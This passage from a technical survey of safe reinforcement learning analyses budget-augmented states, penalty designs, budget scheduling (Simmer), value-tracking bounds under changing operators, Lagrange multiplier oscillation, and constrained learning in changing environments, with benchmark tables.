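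Rewards in the navigation tasks were also low. Sauté's mean reward was negative with both algorithms in all four tasks that involve pressing buttons. Other methods also performed poorly. CPO, which aims only to control the average, still exceeded the limit on average in all eight navigation tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise found that Sauté received very little reward on navigation tasks, but their version was consistently safe.

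Differences between the tasks explain part of the contrast with the original experiments. Sootla and colleagues kept the unsafe area in a fixed place because randomly placed hazards could make the constraint impossible to satisfy. OmniSafe's conversion from a total budget to a discounted one may also contribute, since it can allow large total costs.

A simpler method in the same benchmark ends the episode when the budget runs out and adds no penalty. It earned more reward than Sauté in all 16 navigation comparisons. Its costs never exceeded 25, but in ten of the 16 results the mean was exactly 25 with a standard deviation of zero. In those ten, the environment evidently stopped the agent at the limit in every episode. Like n = 0, this method discourages exceeding the budget only through lost future rewards, and the results don't show that the agent would stay within the budget if nothing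 stopped it.

### Penalties that depend on the size of the violation

Sauté's penalty is the same for small and large violations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the penalty proportional to cost. The agent receives no penalty while its total cost C is within the budget B. At the step that exceeds the budget, the penalty is λ times the total cost so far, and at each later step it is λ times the new cost. The total penalty for a trajectory over the budget is therefore λC.

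The penalty still jumps by λB at the limit, but the jump can be small. In a grid world with pits, a goal reward of 100 and a limit of B = 2, λ values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while λ = 0.001 had almost no effect. With λ = 10, the jump is 20, one fifth of the goal reward, so the critic does not have to fit values of −20,000.

A second version has a penalty of only λ(C − B), with no jump. It can still prevent violations completely if each unit of cost above the budget gains at most λ in reward. Jiang and colleagues show that each λ > 0 in this version corresponds to a limit on the expected excess cost, and that this limit tends to zero as λ grows.

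They also divide the penalty at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discount. A late violation then counts as much as an early one, so the required penalty no longer grows exponentially with the delay. But the penalties before discounting still grow exponentially over the episode. The reward also depends on t, so t must be added to their augmented state to make the process Markov.

In the grid world, two algorithms with this penalty met a limit on average cost after about 1,000 episodes, while an earlier method achieved a higher reward but had more than twice the permitted cost. The comparison did not include Sauté or report how many trajectories exceeded the limit, so it does not show that a graded penalty is safer than a flat one.

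### Separate critics for reward and cost

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave the penalty out of the reward. They argue that a flat penalty gives the agent little information about how to reduce a violation, and that a critic combining reward and penalty becomes invalid whenever the penalty changes. Their agent, a modified SAC, also observes its remaining budget, but it has separate critics for reward and cost, and the cost critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost. The actor maximises expected reward minus a multiplier times the expected excess E max(C − B, 0), so neither critic has to represent a jump caused by the penalty.

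The method matched or outperformed tuned OmniSafe baselines, including Sauté, in six speed-limit tasks, and clearly outperformed them in 16 navigation tasks. Part of the advantage may come from the distributional critics, which the baselines lacked. A version with a discounted budget did much worse than all the others. Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute this partly to the wide range of budgets that rescaling produces.

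They also measured how often the agent exceeded a budget of 25 in CarGoal1, using 1,000 episodes for each of five seeds:

| Constraint and training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess, random initial budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Expected excess, one fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Mean cost, random initial budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Mean cost, one fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
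| Mean cost, budget not in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |

Under the mean-cost constraint, adding the budget to the state barely changed the return, which fits the theorem that such constraints do not require memory. The expected excess is zero only if C ≤ B with probability one, so an exact solution under the expected-excess constraint would never exceed the budget. The trained agents exceeded it in 0.7% to 9.4% of episodes. Some of these violations may come from a small tolerance that Moghimi and Ávila Pires add because the constraint may be impossible to satisfy with any margin. Others may come from errors in the estimated cost distribution. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation of the method.

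## Changing targets and changing environments during training

The error bounds for neural-network critics assume that the critic is learning one fixed function. During training, that function can change for several reasons. Adding the remaining budget to the state fully removes only one of them, and it creates others:

| What changes | Effect of adding the remaining budget to the state |
|---|---|
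| Costs incurred earlier in the episode | Removes the problem |
| Steps left before a time limit | None, unless the state also includes the time |
| Training data, as the policy changes | None |
| A Lagrange multiplier | None, unless the state also includes the multiplier |
| A scheduled starting budget | Reduces it to a change of starting state |
| A scheduled penalty n | Creates a changing reward |
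| An estimated safety cost | Creates changing transition probabilities |
| The environment | None |

Sootla and colleagues prove Sauté's Bellman equation for problems with no time limit, but they train on episodes that have one. Suppose an agent has one unit of budget left, and any costly action uses all of it. One costly action gives a reward of 5 and is always available, while another gives 10 and becomes available with probability 0.1 at each step. When only the first is available, the agent should wait at every step except the last, when it should take the 5. The state and the budget are the same each time, so a policy that doesn't observe the time cannot follow this rule.

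In a footnote, they also concede that learning the value functions is still partly non-stationary, because the agent keeps collecting new data. This does little harm to tabular Q-learning, since the optimal values don't depend on the exploration policy, but in an actor-critic method the critic has to update its estimates as the actor's policy changes.

If the agent is still estimating the safety cost, its estimate determines the next budget, so the transitions depend on the estimate. In the Left/Right example with a budget of 2, γ = 0.9 and a large enough penalty, the agent can play Left twice if its estimated cost is 0.99, for a value of 1.9. If the estimate rises to 1.01, playing Left twice exceeds the budget and the value falls to 1. The budgets in stored transitions also become outdated, so the algorithm has to recompute them.

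### Scheduling the budget or the penalty

A designer may change the budget or the penalty during training, for example to make the agent cautious at first. In Sauté, the starting budget B appears only in z_0 = B. Neither the update of z nor the reshaped reward depends on B, so raising it from 10 to 25 leaves the Bellman operator and its fixed point V_n(s, z) unchanged. What the agent has correctly learned about a remaining budget of 8, for example, is still correct after the change.

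Changing the starting budget affects how often the agent visits each augmented state. With a neural network, this alters which errors training reduces most. It also changes the policy gradient, which averages over starting states. If γ_c = 1, an agent that has always started with a budget of 10 has no data on larger budgets unless it relabels its transitions.

Scaling costs by the budget can remove the advantage of a fixed operator. Sauté's implementation divides costs by the budget B so that z starts at 1, which gives z′ = (z − c/B)/γ_c. Changing B therefore changes the transitions. It also changes the meaning of z, since z = 0.5 is 5 units of cost under a budget of 10 but 12.5 under a budget of 25. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the largest planned budget, avoids both changes.

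Changing the penalty n on a schedule alters the reward in every state where the safety budget has been exceeded, and therefore the Bellman operator. With γ = 0.99, raising n from 100 to 200 moves the value of such a state from −10,000 to −20,000, so estimates that had converged to the old value are now wrong.

### Simmer

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, propose Simmer, which schedules the starting budget. Sauté doesn't address violations during training, but they had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost. Simmer therefore starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the target, training for one epoch before each adjustment. They assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule.

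One version, PI Simmer, starts from a planned sequence of budgets. After each epoch, it subtracts the observed cost from the planned budget, then changes the actual budget by a small multiple of this difference plus a small multiple of the sum of recent differences. The multiples in the pendulum experiment were 0.01 and 0.005. With these values, if the planned budget is 20, the cost is 26 and the recent differences sum to −10, the basic controller lowers the budget by 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11.

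Q Simmer uses a small Q-learning agent that moves up and down a list of budgets. The agent earns a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when costs are well above it or raising the budget when costs are well below it, and a reward of 1 for keeping or raising the budget when costs are close to it. The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't cover this agent because its rewards depend on how much the main agent has learned, its learning rate is constant, and its update has no discount, which means its values can grow without limit.

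On the pendulum task with an almost-sure constraint, both versions exceeded the budget on fewer training trajectories than Sauté PPO. PI Simmer did better, but it needs a planned schedule. Neither prevented an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider inevitable without further assumptions about the environment.

They also tested Simmer with a limit on average cost in six Safety Gym tasks, where it raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The comparison method, PID Lagrangian, adjusts a multiplier and had no such schedule. The cost rate below measures cost per step during training:

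| Task | Cost rate, Simmer | Cost rate, PID Lagrangian | Final cost, Simmer | Final cost, PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.0177 | 0.0251 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| PointButton1 | 0.0183 | 0.0256 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| PointPush1 | 0.0177 | 0.0228 | 25.9 | 23.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.0178 | 0.0255 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| CarButton1 | 0.0181 | 0.0255 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| CarPush1 | 0.0144 | 0.0201 | 17.6 | 19.4 |

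Simmer's cost rate was 22% to 30% lower, but its budget schedule alone could account for most of this. Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so an agent that uses a full budget of 25 has a cost rate of 0.025. If training spent equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, the average budget was 17.5, or a rate of 0.0175. Simmer's rates are close to this in five of the six tasks. By the end of training, Simmer had a higher mean cost than PID Lagrangian in four tasks and a lower mean return in four, although most of these differences were small compared with the variation in the results.

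Adding the budget to the state helped even without a schedule. On the pendulum with a limit on average cost, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging, but with the budget in its state, its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. Policies under such a limit don't need memory in principle, so the budget probably made learning easier rather than making a better policy possible. Sootla and colleagues suggest that it helps because the agent can always see how close it is to a violation, which it would otherwise learn only after the episode.

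The Simmer paper proves no theorems about the method and lists the lack of provable safety guarantees as a limitation. With Sauté's fixed penalty, a convergence theorem for the augmented problem could still apply, because the budget schedule doesn't change the Bellman operator. The Lagrangian version lacks this advantage because a new budget generally changes the best multiplier, and therefore the penalized reward.

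### How closely value iteration follows a moving target

If the Bellman operator changes slowly, value iteration can follow it at a distance. Let T_k be the operator at sweep k and V∗_k its fixed point. Suppose that every T_k is a γ-contraction and that consecutive fixed points differ by at most δ. At each sweep, the algorithm makes one exact update, V_{k+1} = T_k V_k, and then the operator changes. Write e_k for the error ‖V_k − V∗_k‖. The update shrinks the error by a factor of γ and the change adds at most δ:

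e_{k+1} ≤ ‖T_k V_k − T_k V∗_k‖ + ‖V∗_k − V∗_{k+1}‖ ≤ γe_k + δ

Applying this repeatedly gives e_k ≤ γ^k e_0 + δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), so the error settles at no more than δ/(1 − γ). Just after an update and before the next change, it is at most γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, these limits are 100 and 99.

To find δ, one compares the operators themselves. Suppose the old operator T and the new operator S give results at most η apart for every value function, and let V and W be their fixed points. Then

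‖V − W‖ ≤ ‖TV − TW‖ + ‖TW − SW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖ + η

and so ‖V − W‖ ≤ η/(1 − γ). *Tracking Drift* (2026) uses this argument to bound the effect of changing rewards and transitions, and *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with a tracking bound. Neither result is specific to augmented states, but both apply to them for any finite penalty, because the operator is then a γ-contraction.

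Suppose a schedule raises the penalty n by 1 at every sweep, with γ = 0.99. Then η = 1, δ = 100, and the error can reach 10,000, as it does for overspent states in a problem that never ends. The critic's estimates for these states lag 100 sweeps behind, so when n is 1,000 they match the correct values for n = 900. Once the schedule stops, the error takes another 917 sweeps to fall below 1.

A large penalty also makes values more sensitive to changes in the environment. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step in a safe state, so that state is worth 100. If the environment changes so that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a state with no further reward, the value falls to about 91. If the same chance leads instead to an overspent state with n = 200, the value falls to about −1,711.

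*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves that optimal values change at most in proportion to changes in the costs and transition probabilities. No such bound holds for the discount factor. For example, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the value of a constant reward of 1 per step from 1,000 to 10,000.

### What noise and approximation add

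Q-learning moves each entry only a fraction α of the way towards a noisy target. Even if the targets have no noise and the algorithm updates all entries together, the contraction factor rises from γ to 1 − α(1 − γ), and the tracking bound becomes δ/(α(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 instead of 100.

A larger α reduces this lag but makes the estimate noisier. If a single estimate is updated without bootstrapping and its target has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the noise in the estimate settles at σ√(α/(2 − α)). Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces it from 0.23σ to 0.07σ but makes the lag ten times as long. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds the cumulative squared error for policy evaluation and similar updates, including the effect of noise correlated over time.

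The standard convergence theorems use step sizes that shrink to zero, which work poorly when the target keeps moving. With α = 1/k, the estimate is the average of all its past targets. If the target moves steadily by δ per update, the estimate lags by about kδ/2 after k updates, so the lag grows without bound. Csáji and Monostori prove a relaxed form of convergence for value iteration, Q-learning and temporal-difference learning. If the changes in the environment stay bounded in the limit, the estimates end up within a bounded distance of the optimal values.

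With a neural network, each update also has a fitting error. If this error is at most ε at every augmented state, the bound for full updates becomes (δ + ε)/(1 − γ). In the earlier example with n = 200, a fitting error of 1% of the range adds 20,000 to the bound. The bound does not apply to the two-state example of a diverging critic, because the fitting error there grows without limit.

### Why multipliers oscillate

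Lagrangian methods change the learning target in every training run, because each change to the multiplier λ changes the penalized reward. With costs of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, raising λ by 0.1 can change the values by up to 10. Including the multiplier in the state avoids this problem, as does using a fixed reward based on accumulated violation.

Many deep-learning versions train separate critics for reward and cost, Q_r and Q_c, and the actor maximises Q_r − λQ_c. *SGPC* (2026) describes this arrangement and adds a further constraint to the actor's update to stabilise training. With separate critics, a change in λ leaves both correct for the current policy, and they become outdated only when the policy changes in response.

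The delay in that response is enough to cause oscillation. Let x be the excess cost, and suppose that each policy update lowers x by λ − λ∗, while each multiplier update raises λ by 0.01x. If the algorithm makes both updates simultaneously, x and λ complete a cycle about every 63 updates. Each cycle is about 37% larger than the one before, until λ reaches its lower limit of zero.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel describe the usual multiplier update as integral control, which reacts to the accumulated error. They add a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its rate of change. In the example, if the policy responds to λ + 0.1x instead of λ, the swings shrink by about 5% per update.

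However, damping doesn't guarantee a safe policy. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared the standard update, a PID update and the best fixed multiplier on eight tasks, with ten seeds each. No method was consistently best, even within a single task. In PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 10, the mean cost was 27.5 with the PID update and 9.1 with the standard update. In PointPush1, with a limit of 25, only the PID update met the limit. The paper tested only one set of PID parameters, without a derivative term, so other settings might do better.

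*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average costs. These methods adjust a multiplier for a policy that uses the original state, and their results don't cover augmented states.

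### A multiplier for every state

A constraint that must hold from every starting state needs a separate multiplier for each state, so in a continuous state space a neural network has to represent the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes oscillation worse. When training raises the multiplier near a hazard, the network's output may also rise in safe areas nearby. And when the policy changes which states it visits, the network may lose the high multiplier it had learned for a dangerous state that is no longer visited.

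Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty on violations, and it trains the multiplier network by regression towards the target

max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)

where F(s) is the violation from state s and ρ is the weight of the quadratic penalty. If λ(s) = 1, ρ = 2 and F(s) = 0.3, the target is 1.6. The quadratic penalty makes the policy face this higher price immediately, before the network has learned it, so it acts like the proportional term in a PID controller. The algorithm increases ρ while violations remain too large, up to a fixed maximum.

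Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge, in a weak sense, to an optimal solution, and that every weak limit point of the sequence of policies is optimal. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, exact optimisation at every iteration and a network that can represent the multipliers exactly. It also assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the violation is convex. The return is often not concave. In the Left/Right example, the expected reward p/(1 − p) is convex in p.

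The theorem's strict constraint allows no violations, so there is no remaining budget to track, although the experiments allow a small tolerance. On eight simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, ALaM combined with SAC trained more smoothly than an earlier multiplier network and had the best overall balance of return and cost. Replacing the regression with ordinary gradient ascent made training oscillate more.

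### When the environment changes

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the task changes abruptly during training. In one benchmark, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, twice in that order, without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO's costs jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned.

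Coursey and colleagues' method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It avoided these jumps and cut the average total cost from about 69,000 to 25,000, but its success rate was 14%, compared with 85% for CPO. None of the tested methods included the remaining cost budget in the state. Adding it would give the agent information about how much cost it could still incur, but not about how the new task works.

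*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that constraints fixed at design time can stop being valid when the environment changes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, combines forecasts of such changes with a remaining budget. The simplest version of the rule divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action that would use more than this share. The full version lowers the share when it predicts more danger. In a simulated motorway-merging task, the complete system had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or no constraints.

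If the agent knows the current cost of each action and always has a permitted one, the simple rule never exceeds the budget, however the environment changes. But it prevents the agent from concentrating its costs in a few steps. With a budget of 10 and 50 steps left, each step may cost at most 10/50 = 0.2. Even if the agent then incurs no costs, the rule blocks an action with a cost of 1 until the last ten steps. The policy observes the state and an estimate of the environment's condition, but not the remaining budget, which determines which actions the rule blocks. The process it faces therefore still depends on past costs.

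Theoretical work on changing environments usually measures dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each episode. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates dynamic regret to the total change in rewards and transitions between episodes, but has no safety constraint. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies rewards and constraints that vary over time under limits on expected cost. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lets an adversary change the constraints and counts violations so that safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. The goal is for total violation to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, which still permits violations in some episodes.

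*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) guarantees both zero violations and dynamic regret that grows more slowly than time, as long as the constraints change slowly. The guarantee is for online optimisation, where a decision doesn't affect the states the agent faces later. When the state includes a remaining budget, every cost reduces what the agent can do afterwards, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.
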